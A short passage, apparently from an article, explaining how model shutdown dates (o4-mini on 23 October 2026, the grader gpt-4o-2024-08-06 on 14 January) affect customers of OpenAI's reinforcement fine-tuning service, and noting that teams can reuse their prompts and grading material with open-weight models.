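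The January date may make little practical difference for reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI's guide lists only one supported model, o4-mini, whose snapshot had a shutdown date of 23 October 2026. If OpenAI withdrew that snapshot from training on the same day, customers could no longer repeat a run after that, even though the service stays open for more than two more months. They also lost the models they had trained, because fine-tuned models shut down with their base model.

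The guide's example grader, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, will shut down on 14 January, eight days after the last jobs. A team that used a similar set-up can still use its prompts, grading instructions and test questions to train an open-weight model elsewhere.
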